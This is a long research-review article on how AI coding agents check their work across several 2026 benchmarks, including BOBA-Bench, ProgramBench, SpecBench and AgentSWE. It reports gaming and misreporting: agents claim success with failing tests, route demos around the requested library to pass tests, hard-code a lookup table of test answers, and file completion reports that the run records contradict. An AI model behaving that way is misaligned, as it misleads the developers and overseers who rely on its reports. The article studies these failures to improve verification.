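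Forgetting may matter too. In earlier runs, which kept one conversation for the whole chain, Fable 5 got every request right at its own step in 66% of chains. With a new conversation for each request, it had no failure of any kind in 36% of first attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 44% and 33%. Cuadron and Gupta didn't design the runs to measure memory, and they warn that scores from the two set-ups aren't interchangeable. Still, Fable 5's 30-point gap is large enough that I would not blame all the failures on missing verification.

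### What agents checked before submitting

Cuadron and Gupta searched the records of all 55,487 submissions from first attempts and found that agents had run a test tool before 97% of them. The lowest rate for any model was 90%.

A passing test run was little evidence that the work was correct. Submissions that followed one failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Of the submissions that failed, 96% followed some test run and 59% followed a passing one. These figures imply that about 61% of all submissions followed a passing run, and that the rest failed about 9% of the time.

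So a developer learns almost nothing from seeing that the agent's last tests passed. The testing may still have been useful, because agents presumably caught many errors in earlier test runs and fixed them before submitting. That benefit is hard to measure because agents tested 97% of submissions, which leaves hardly any untested work for comparison.

To find out whether agents wrote tests or claimed success, which the census doesn't record, the researchers drew a separate sample of 600 submissions from the earlier single-conversation runs. The sample contains 60 silent misses and 60 accepted submissions from each of five models. The researchers classified the commands, outputs and closing messages using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

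| What the agent did | Silent misses | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Ran the project's existing test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Wrote a test file, including temporary ones | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Saw a test fail | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Ended with a passing test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Claimed success | 79.3% | 69.7% |
| Ended with a passing run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

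Every behaviour in the table was at least as common before a silent miss as before an accepted submission, and writing tests was about twice as common. The likely reason is that agents test more on harder requests but still make more mistakes on them, not that writing tests causes mistakes. Agents wrote few tests in either group, perhaps partly because they were told not to modify existing ones.

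In 184 misses, the agent ended with a passing run and claimed success. In 93 of these, the run was the project's existing test suite, which rarely covers a new feature. In the other 91, it was the agent's own script or a selected part of the tests.

In at least 43 of the 300 misses (14%), the agent submitted its work even though the last mention of a test in its own output showed that test failing. The same test later failed in grading.

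The rates for claimed success are the least reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed success in 40% of its misses and GPT-6 Astra in 98%, but the rate depends heavily on whether a model writes a closing message. When the researchers reimplemented their rules independently, the share of misses with both a passing run and a success claim was 56% instead of 61%.

### Broken, missing and unreachable behaviour

When a chain first failed, the agent had most often broken something the request hadn't asked it to change. Judged by the hidden tests alone, 44% of first failures included a regression, usually in the agent's own earlier work. In 38% of first failures, all the new request's tests passed and only older behaviour broke, so a developer who tried only the new feature would have accepted the result.

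One case comes from Cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels attached to a function to give it extra behaviour. Two of them, used alone, had to register the function as a command. GPT-5.6 Sol built this correctly. Request 9 was to make the three decorators work when stacked on one function. In a new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve. It saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", which was its own work on request 8, and concluded that there was nothing to preserve. It redesigned the decorators, tested the stacked form and submitted. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 now failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

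In another case, on the lkml project, outdated tests led Fable 5 to undo part of requests 2 and 3. Request 2 was to omit the colon from names in certain output, but the visible tests still required it because BOBA-Bench keeps the developers' updated tests hidden. While working on request 4, Fable 5 noticed the two failing tests, confirmed that they had failed before it started, and put the colon back. It then reported that all 87 tests passed. It repaired the damage at request 7.

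The agents didn't have the updated tests that an ordinary project would have, so regressions are probably more likely in BOBA-Bench than on a team that adds tests with every change. When the researchers left the tests for earlier requests visible in the authorship experiment, success rates were 4–5 points higher for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Outdated tests may also explain why a failing local run was such a weak sign of a real mistake.

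For the remaining causes, Cuadron and Gupta used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to label all 4,787 failed requests. It attributed 14% to parts of the specification that the agent left out, 11% to wrong logic, and 7% to working code that the program never reached by the route the tests used. In FeatureLoop, only 5% of failures came mainly from a behaviour the agent never built, though its categories differ.

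These labels are rough. In an earlier check, two models chose the same label only 55% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also flagged the benchmark itself as a possible cause in a third of failures. A second model, Fable 5.1, reran those cases along with the unlabelled ones. It attributed 795 of them, 17% of all failures, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it, and 743 others to the agent. If it is right about the 795, the agents are somewhat better than their chain scores suggest.

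### Reviews by other agents

A second agent was barely better than guessing at catching the mistakes an agent missed in its own code. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models review 1,090 wrong implementations from the chains, each paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests. They were right 53% of the time.

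As reviewers, the four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77–95% of wrong implementations and rejected few correct ones. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong code, but also rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs. The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37–52% of other models'.

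The cases were harder than average because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already missed the error. Some implementations counted as wrong because they broke something requested earlier, which a reviewer might not have been able to tell from the latest specification. So the result doesn't mean agents are useless at finding ordinary bugs.

Other studies have also found strict reviewing. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six older or smaller models as reviewers of fixes by GPT-5.4. Given evidence that they had organised but not checked, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of defective fixes but rejected 86% of acceptable ones.

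Adding the official test results improved both rates for five of the six reviewers, and two of them classified all 122 fixes correctly. The same tests defined the right answers, which made the task easy, but the result shows that reviewers can use decisive evidence when they have it. Producing such evidence automatically was much harder. Guo and colleagues combined automatic code analysis with generated tests and caught 76% of defects, but still rejected 66% of acceptable fixes.

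### One message that verification failed

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much an agent gains from a reliable outside check. If a hidden test for the work so far was failing after any of the first 19 requests, the agent got one repair round. For that round, the agent started a new conversation with the latest specification and a message that external verification had failed, with no details of what was wrong.

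Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. All ten models improved, seven of them by a statistically clear amount. GLM-5.3 went from 46% to 69% and Fable 5 from 52% to 64%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 1 point. Repairs also did damage. The share of chains in which something that had worked broke at some point rose from 35% to 41% on average. An agent in a repair round has to figure out from scratch how the code works before it can fix it.

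Some of the gain may come from the second try rather than the message that the first had failed. No condition tested this by giving agents an extra round on failed work without telling them it had failed. Starting a new conversation on broken code didn't help, but those agents went straight to the next request without a second try at the failed one.

In the single-conversation runs, agents repaired 29–45% of their silent misses after one message. After a successful repair, they failed the next request 3–12% of the time, compared with 23–31% after an unsuccessful one. Agents probably repair the easier mistakes, so not all of that difference is due to the repair. Still, the difference suggests that checking each feature before requesting the next is worthwhile.

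More specific feedback helped more than repetition. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 46% of its misses in one round when given the names of the failing tests, and 30% when given only the bare message. With the bare message, it needed about four rounds to reach 46%, and it had repaired 54% after eight.

The hidden tests also check work more reliably than most developers could, so the researchers added false alarms by rejecting some correct submissions. They did this on 100 chains, again in a single conversation. When they rejected one correct submission in ten, GPT-5.6 Sol's chain completion fell by 2 points and GPT-6 Astra's did not fall. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit. Agents almost always changed something in response to a false alarm, but they broke the work less than 2% of the time. When each repair began in a new conversation, they broke something that worked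 in 4–11% of cases.

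## Rebuilding a whole program: what agents check before they stop

Agents in BOBA-Bench nearly always ran tests before submitting, but the tests rarely covered the new feature. An agent recreating an existing program has a much better check, because it can run the original on any input and see the correct output. If agents still stop too early on these tasks, the reason can't be that they have nothing to check against.

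*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent only a finished program and its documentation, and the agent has to write new source code that behaves identically. The 200 programs are all open source and range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. The agent may run the original but not decompile it, and it has no internet access. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per task, check whether the new program's behaviour matches. Agents chose to stop in 98.1% of the benchmark's first 1,800 runs, so the time limit rarely mattered.

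In November 2026, Lyu, Yin and Zhang at the University of Illinois used ProgramBench to study Codex. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* mainly examines whether subagents are worth their cost. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of the work and report back. To find out where any benefit came from, the researchers also studied how a single agent checks its work and when it stops.

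### Differential testing

Differential testing means running two programs on the same input and comparing the results. Suppose the original program counts the words in a file, and an agent has written a copy:

| Input | Original | Agent's copy |
|---|---|---|
| "to be or not to be" | 6 | 6 |
| "a well-known fact" | 3 | 4 |
| An empty file | 0 | Crashes |
| A file that doesn't exist | "No such file", as error output | "No such file", as normal output |

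An agent that tried only the first input would conclude that its copy works. The second and third inputs expose faults without anyone having to work out beforehand how the program treats a hyphen. The expected results also can't contain the agent's misreadings, as they can when the agent writes the tests. But differential testing covers only the inputs the agent thinks to try.

The fault in the last row is easier to miss. Command-line programs send results and error messages through separate channels, but the output from both looks the same on a screen. A comparison catches this fault only if it keeps the channels separate.

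### All 17 runs stopped after a passing check

Lyu and colleagues read the final steps of 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent's program passed a check, the agent saved its work or built the program from a clean copy, and then it declared the task complete.

A careful agent would also stop on a passing check, but these checks covered too little. On atlas, a tool for managing database structure, the three runs stopped with only 45–50% of the hidden tests passing. The agent stopped after 10–27 minutes on atlas and three other hard tasks, well short of the four-hour limit.

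The agent never connected to a database in any of its three runs on Skeema, another database tool. It ran the original program and its copy against servers it couldn't reach, then compared the connection errors. The errors matched, but this didn't test how the copy would behave with a working database, and many hidden tests later failed. Setting up a database server may have been difficult without internet access.

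On gittype, a typing-practice tool, all three runs merged error output with normal output before comparing the programs. The original sends some messages as error output, but the copies sent them as normal output. In each run, this difference accounted for 56 to 75 of the failures on hidden tests that both runs with subagents passed.

An agent can also lose track of something it has already found. In *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 rebuilt gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. It saw the full list of function groups at its fourth step, but six never came up again in the remaining 25 steps. The finished program left them out, and 126 tests failed. Chen and colleagues then had one agent explore each original program and write down its behaviour before a second agent wrote any code. This raised test pass rates by 6.9–21.3% across four models.

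### An instruction to probe the original first

Lyu and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. ProgramBench's standard prompt already tells the agent to test the original program extensively before writing code. They added a more specific two-sentence instruction, which they call the probe sentence. It tells the agent to list the original's commands, options and input formats, run each one, and record the exact outputs and exit codes (the numbers a program returns to signal success or failure). The agent should then write its program and check it against every recorded behaviour before finishing.

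Three generations of the same model family attempted 16 hard tasks, first alone with the standard prompt, then alone with the probe sentence, and then with permission to use subagents. Each run ended when the agent stopped or after four hours. In the table, scores and costs are averages, differential tests are medians, and changes are relative to the same model working alone.

| Model | Set-up | Hidden tests passed | Cost per task | Differential tests |
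|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Alone | 56.4% | $5.99 | 15.3 |
| | Alone, with probe sentence | +6.7 points | +50% | 23.5 |
| | With subagents | +8.8 points | +275% | 17 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Alone | 55.5% | $1.97 | 7 |
| | Alone, with probe sentence | +0.8 points | +5% | 8 |
| | With subagents | +6.0 points | +291% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Alone | 73.5% | $6.96 | 19 |
| | Alone, with probe sentence | −1.5 points | −9% | 10 |
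| | With subagents | +2.8 points | +176% | 56 |

Lyu and colleagues priced all three models at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, so the dollar figures for the newer models reflect their token use, not what a customer would pay.

GPT-5.6 Sol gained about three quarters as much from the probe sentence as from subagents, for less than a fifth of the extra cost. On atlas, its average score rose from 47% (at a cost of about $2) to 75% with the sentence (about $4) and 77% with subagents (about $31).

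The median gain was 1.3 points, though. Five tasks improved by 12–28 points, while the other ten that could be scored averaged no gain. Lyu and colleagues did two runs with the sentence on each of four of the five improved tasks, and all eight runs beat every standard run on the same task, so those gains are unlikely to be luck. Runs with the sentence also took 55% longer on average, so some of the benefit may come from extra work of any kind rather than better checks.

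*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) reports a similar effect with a different harness and all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Its prompt was much longer and asked for separate planning, implementation and verification phases. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 out of 1, and its cost from $0.24 to $0.38 per task. Teams that used extra agents only for planning scored about 0.63 to 0.64, at $1.12–1.24 per task. The prompt didn't help the older Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.51 without it and 0.49 with it.

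### Why the newer models gained little

When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated a ProgramBench task under the same conditions, its score changed by about 7 points on average. If tasks vary independently, an average over 16 tasks would still change by roughly 2 points by chance. The 6.7-point gain for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably real, but the small changes for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol could easily be noise.

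GPT-6.1 Sol had less to gain. Working alone, it kept going for 67 minutes on average, against 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it already passed 88% of the tests on atlas. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it may check about as much as it needs to without a reminder. The probe sentence made it stop sooner and roughly halved the number of differential tests it ran. Possibly the agent stops once it has worked through a list of recorded behaviours, whereas without a list it would have kept looking for differences.

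That explanation doesn't fit GPT-6 Sol, which had room to improve. Working alone, it scored no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and subagents still added 6 points. The instruction changed its behaviour very little, raising the median number of differential tests from seven to eight, and the experiment doesn't show why.

The number of differential tests is a poor guide to how well an agent has checked its work. GPT-5.6 Sol ran barely more of them with subagents than alone (17 against 15.3) but scored 8.8 points higher. A command counts as one test whether it compares one input or loops over hundreds. The count also leaves out commands that run only the original program, which is mostly what GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents did. In ten runs on five hard tasks, the subagents wrote none of the final code.

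The probe sentence produced large gains in Codex but not in dsh, a harness from DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped just as early in dsh on four hard tasks. With the sentence, it scored about the same or slightly higher on two of them and 8–9 points lower on the other two. There was only one run of each kind, so this may be chance.

Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code stopped after an hour on atlas with 82% of tests passing, and reached 92% when told to probe first. The instruction may not explain the improvement, because a second run without it continued to the four-hour limit and also reached 92%.

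Most real projects have no original to compare with. Lyu and colleagues tested this situation on four hard tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents build Python libraries from a written specification. Instead of the probe sentence, they told GPT-5.6 Sol to check every example in the specification before stopping. All eight runs scored lower than every standard run on the same task. On the library boltons, the average fell from 70% to 44%. One run scored zero because the agent left two copies of the package in the folder and the result couldn't be installed. The other losses have no such obvious cause, but they suggest that telling an agent to check more can make the result worse.

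### Subagents at equal cost

On ordinary tasks, a single agent was better value. Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, ten at each difficulty level. It passed 76.2% of tests alone, at an average cost of $5.69, and 77.4% with subagents, at $18.32. The single agent scored higher at every budget up to about $23. Running the subagents on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna brought the cost down to $6.08, close to the single agent's, but the score was slightly lower than the single agent's, at 74.0%.

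Those runs ended when the agent chose to stop, so a single agent might have caught up with the agents that used subagents if it had spent more. To test this, Lyu and colleagues kept agents from stopping early on three hard tasks. Whenever an agent finished, it received an automatic message to keep comparing its program with the original on new inputs. The single agent could work for up to 20 hours. The agents with subagents usually had four hours because they spent money several times faster. They were also told to divide the work into modules.

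At equal cost, the subagents' results depended on the task. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they finished about 9 points ahead on delta, which displays differences between files, and 2 points ahead on lightningcss, which shrinks web style sheets. They finished about 11 points behind on solar, which compiles programs written in Solidity. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they were 10 points ahead on delta, 1 point ahead on lightningcss and 7 points behind on solar. Most of these comparisons rest on one run per set-up, so the small differences on lightningcss mean little.

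Part of the loss on solar came from another narrow check. The main agent added a rule that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every import line. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and none triggered the fault. Two further runs with subagents also scored lower than the single agent, mostly because of tests they had never passed, so this mistake explains only part of the gap.

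### When a long run narrows its effort

More working time doesn't guarantee broader checking. After working alone on delta for 8.2 hours, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 776 of 949 hidden tests. By then its version matched the original in most of its own checks, and it listed only one open item in its notes, syntax highlighting for different programming languages.

Lyu and colleagues continued from this point in three sessions. One kept its conversation, and the other two started with an empty conversation, the same code, the implementation notes and the manual.

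In its next hour, the session that kept its conversation made 55 comparisons with the original, 52 of them about syntax highlighting. Only one of the 173 failing tests concerned highlighting in those languages. The agent changed seven functions, almost all in the highlighter, and passed no additional tests.

The agent couldn't see the hidden tests, so it understandably worked on the one difference it knew about, but it had stopped looking for others. The fresh sessions read the notes and manual and wrote new comparison scripts.

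| First hour after the restart | Kept its conversation | Fresh session 1 | Fresh session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features compared with the original | 6 | 37 | 22 |
| Functions changed | 7 | 23 | 26 |
| Additional hidden tests passed | 0 | 19 | 48 |

The problem began before the harness compacted the continuing conversation shortly after the restart. In the previous three hours, 34 of the agent's 83 comparisons had already been about highlighting.

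Lyu and colleagues cleared the fresh sessions' conversations every three hours. By the time each approach had cost $153 in total, the fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, and the continuing session had reached 82.5%. A separate run with subagents reached 90.1% at the same cost.

The gap of 7 to 9 points comes from one task with one continuing run, and it is not much larger than the usual variation between repeated runs. The record of what each session compared is stronger evidence of narrowing than the scores. On lightningcss and solar, the continuing session kept improving, and the fresh sessions led by only about half a point after the first hour.

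GPT-5.6 Sol's testing narrowed in a different way during its 20-hour run on delta. After six hours, its program matched the original on all 34 examples supplied with the task. The agent then generated its own inputs, including 500 random cases in eight invented languages. In the last six hours, it spent 79% of its rounds of editing and testing on fixing failures on such inputs. The program passed an average of 0.006 more hidden tests per round, down from 0.69 in the first six hours. Many of the remaining failures involved features that the agent now almost never tested, such as navigation between files.

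Starting fresh sessions didn't solve the problem for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made slightly faster progress in the first hour, but 12 more hours of fresh sessions added only 25 tests in one attempt and 43 in the other. The final scores were close to those of a session that kept its conversation.

The agent had also looked at many features without checking them thoroughly. A run with subagents passed 165 tests that the single agent failed, and 144 of those covered features the single agent had compared with the original program at some point. For example, 20 hidden tests cover merge conflicts, which arise when two people change the same lines of a file. The single agent first compared this feature after about an hour and a half, mostly using a supplied example with one ordinary conflict. The hidden tests also included empty sections and markers that were missing or in the wrong order. The single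 agent passed five of the 20 tests, and the run with subagents passed 18.

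## Building a requested component with and without access to the tests

The agents in ProgramBench could run the original program but not the hidden tests, and they often stopped after checks that covered too little. One possible remedy is to let agents run the tests, which Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) tried at Microsoft on a single task in *Building to the Test*. Agents that ran the tests ended up passing nearly all of them, but in most of those runs some of the passing code was outside the component the user had asked for.

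### One data table, 18 attempts

The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. The original uses React, a framework for building web interfaces, and the new version had to use another framework, Angular. The user wanted a library, code that other developers can import into their own pages. The instructions asked for reusable building blocks and explicitly ruled out one-piece demos. The agents got the original's source code, about 5,800 lines, as a specification, so they could look up any behaviour the instructions left open.

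A table library shows nothing on screen until a page uses it. The 222 tests therefore open a demo page in a browser, click and type in it, and check that it behaves like the original. They don't check whether the demo gets its behaviour from the library.

Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot CLI as the harness, once with Claude Opus 4.7 and once with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted the task three times under each of three conditions:

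- **No access.** The agent chose its own checks, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards.
- **Access with a warning.** The agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw each test's name and result but not its code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not … the goal".
- **Access without the warning.** The instructions dropped the warning and some advice on how to work. They told the agent to finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

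All 18 runs ended in a natural stop.

### Disabling the library to see whether the tests still pass

To find out what the scores measured, Ma and colleagues audited row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation in each delivery. For each feature, they checked whether the library had working code and whether the demo called it. A demo that contained its own copy of the behaviour bypassed the library. In some of those cases the library had an unused working version, and in others it had none.

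The researchers then confirmed the audit by ablation, disabling a component to see what depends on it. One GPT-5.5 run had a library function for changing a column's width, but its demo page calculated the width without calling it. When they replaced the function with one that does nothing, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo used its library, the same edit made 12 of the 29 fail. They repeated this for all 12 parts that had an unused library version, and no score changed. Scores fell in all three comparison cases where the demo used the library.

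| Agent | Access to the tests | Tests passed, of 222 (three runs) | Parts bypassing the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

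Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that failed 33 to 74 of the 222 tests. The agents wrote one to 11 files of their own tests per run, but these didn't check the table by clicking and typing in a browser, as a user would. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it because the unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) covered the logic, and the resulting library failed 33 tests. In another run, Claude called its work "complete and verified", but the library failed 57.

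Eleven of the 12 runs with access used the tests, and each of the 11 passed at least 221 of them. In seven of those runs, the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. The most extreme, a GPT-5.5 run, put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library. Its completion report listed standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing, along with 222 passed tests. The remaining run with access, also GPT-5.5, looked at the test tool's help page once and never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes with a real library that passed 161 tests.

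Access to the tests also changed how much work the agents did and what they worked on. Claude took 17–27 minutes without the tests and 65–221 minutes with them, when it ran them 35 to 114 times. All three of its runs without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of tests it had written itself. None of its six runs with access included either, even when the demo used the library throughout. The publishing file was missing partly because Claude chose different build tools.

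### What 18 runs of one task can support

Using the tests clearly raised scores. The worst run that used them passed 32 more tests than the best run that didn't. Some of that gain probably came from the extra hours of work rather than from the information in the test results.

The comparison of bypassed libraries is weaker than it looks in the table. Agents without access to the tests didn't deliver a demo that the tests could run on, so the researchers wrote one for each run and connected it to the agent's library. Those demos could hardly bypass the library. A fairer comparison is how often the library had no working code for a part. In the runs that used the tests, this happened for eight of 44 parts, seven of them in two GPT-5.5 runs. In the runs without access, it happened for one of 24 parts. That part was arrow-key navigation, which a Claude library had no code for, although the audit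 counted it as present. The difference is in the direction Ma and colleagues describe, but it rests on very few runs.

An unused library might also work well. The ablation shows that the tests never used it, so its quality is unknown. For the runs with access, the researchers scored only the agents' demos, though they could have connected the unused libraries to demos of their own, as they did for the runs without access.

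Claude bypassed the library in two of three runs without the warning and in none of three with it, so the warning may have helped. But even if the warning had no effect, both bypasses would fall in the unwarned runs by chance one time in five. GPT-5.5 used the tests in two of its warned runs and bypassed the library in both.

The experiment shows that this can happen with capable agents, honest tests and an explicit request for a library. It doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere, which Ma and colleagues leave open. They tested one task in one harness, and both models are several releases old.

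### Visible and hidden tests on 30 larger programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for a similar problem across 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that it can run while it works. A second set of tests stays hidden. The researchers subtract the share of hidden tests that the program passes from the share of visible tests:

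$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification requires the combinations too, and a reference program passes both sets. In one run, the agent wrote separate code for each kind of query. The resulting program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

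Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most set-ups, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden test scores was roughly 43–48 points.

In the paper's headline result, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that nine runs in ten stay below) grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though the body of the paper gives 27. The typical gap may grow more slowly. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor for any particular task. Zhao and colleagues put the worst-case gap at 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

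The researchers call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a metric without achieving what it is meant to capture. That label is too strong for most cases. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an honest but limited agent would also show a gap, and the study didn't run any agent without the visible tests for comparison. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero. When they read the generated code, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and features that failed to work together were much more common.

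In one of the rare exploits, access to the tests did lead an agent away from the task, which was to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version passed more visible tests, so it kept the lookup table.

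### Agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tests coding agents on building or improving other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent starts from nothing. In another ten it adds features to an existing agent, and in the last five it tries to raise an existing agent's score on a benchmark. For the first two kinds, the coding agent can test its work on two example cases and gets scores and comments back. The researchers then run the finished agent on six hidden cases, some of which test requirements that the examples leave out. A language model grades the results.

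Scores on the examples were a poor predictor of scores on the hidden cases. Eleven runs that started from nothing scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The small model Qwen3.6 built one of these agents to answer questions about databases. The agent recognised phrases from its two examples and ran queries written for them. It scored 96 on the examples and failed all six hidden cases.

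Part of that gap exists because the hidden cases include requirements that the examples never tested. The five score-raising tasks avoid this problem by drawing visible and hidden cases from the same pool. On those tasks, the agents' changes gained 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. Some of the visible gain is luck, since the researchers kept the version with the best visible score, which often led by a single case. Other changes were clearly built around the visible cases. On a benchmark of office work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added instructions, selected by keyword, for the kinds of task it had seen. The score rose by 59.4 points on visible cases and fell by 15.1 on hidden ones.

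Wang and colleagues also compared 61 completion reports with the record of each run. They counted a report as unsupported only if the record contradicted it, so they accepted a report that honestly described passing examples even if the hidden cases failed.

| What the report said | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| The work was complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work was partly complete or had failed | 21 | 0 |

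All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. If the two kinds of report were equally likely to be wrong, the chance of this would be less than 2%. The result is less surprising than it looks, because a report that admits failure makes fewer claims that a record could contradict. A developer can therefore put some trust in an admission of failure, but 21 reports are too few to treat such admissions as always accurate. Most claims of completion also matched the record, though this doesn't mean that the delivered agent worked.

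In four of the six unsupported reports from tasks that started from scratch, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both examples, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated one round after the grader had given both examples 5 out of 100.

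### When more tests help

Despite these results, hiding all tests from agents would probably make their work worse. On two AgentSWE tasks, giving agents two examples instead of none raised the average hidden score from 0 to 34 for translating papers and from 4 to 34 for making slides. With four examples, the scores were 33 for papers and 15 for slides. The drop for slides may be due to chance, since each condition had three runs, but the gains from the first two examples are large.

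Zhao and colleagues tried adding visible tests that combine features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points. The gap widened by 25 points on the C compiler, where the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once, and barely changed on several other tasks. An agent can learn from extra tests that it has neglected a requirement and still be unable to meet it.

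An agent also cannot respond to a failure that no test reveals. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes 55 programs that passed their visible tests on the first attempt. The model therefore revised none of them, and five failed the hidden tests.

The gap persists with current models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, long engineering tasks with some test cases provided. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the models' work scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on hidden ones, while the models predicted a gap of 5.5 points. The gap was smaller when the provided cases represented the hidden ones better. It averaged 10.6 points on tasks where both were of the same kind and 23.8 points where the hidden cases were designed to differ. On five of the same-kind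 tasks, it was 3.1 points or less.

Another task in the benchmark was to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the Python language. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the interpreter that runs them, and measured its progress only on those programs. More checking of that sort made no measurable difference to the hidden scores on two other tasks, where Cole and colleagues gave finished runs an extra hour and told the agent in some of them to validate each change on the provided cases.

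Even a large professional test suite can leave out an entire kind of requirement. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 build a C compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of the effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because if the check is imperfect, "Claude will solve the wrong problem". The compiler can build the Linux kernel, and it passed about 99% of the GCC torture tests, a standard suite.

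Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler on SpecBench's compiler tests, which had not been used to develop it. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combine features, but it also accepted many invalid programs that a C compiler should reject with an error message, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The torture tests check that valid programs run correctly, so the agents had no reason to work on rejecting invalid ones.

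An agent tends to put its effort into whatever the tests measure, so adding tests helps a developer only as far as they cover the request. In the data table experiment, another 200 tests of the same demo could all have passed without using the library. It would be better to add a page written by someone else that imports the library and runs the existing tests on it. An agent would then need a working library to get a perfect score.

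## Fixing one bug: agent-written tests, budgets and when to stop

Fixing a bug is a much smaller job than building a component library or a compiler, and researchers have recorded many thousands of agents' attempts to do it. They can use these recordings to measure what an agent gains from the effort it puts into checking its work.

Most of this evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports that a team led by OpenAI screened by hand. The reports come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a report and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix.

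### How often agents write new tests

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on all 500 tasks. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the figures here are from its November revision. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

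| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
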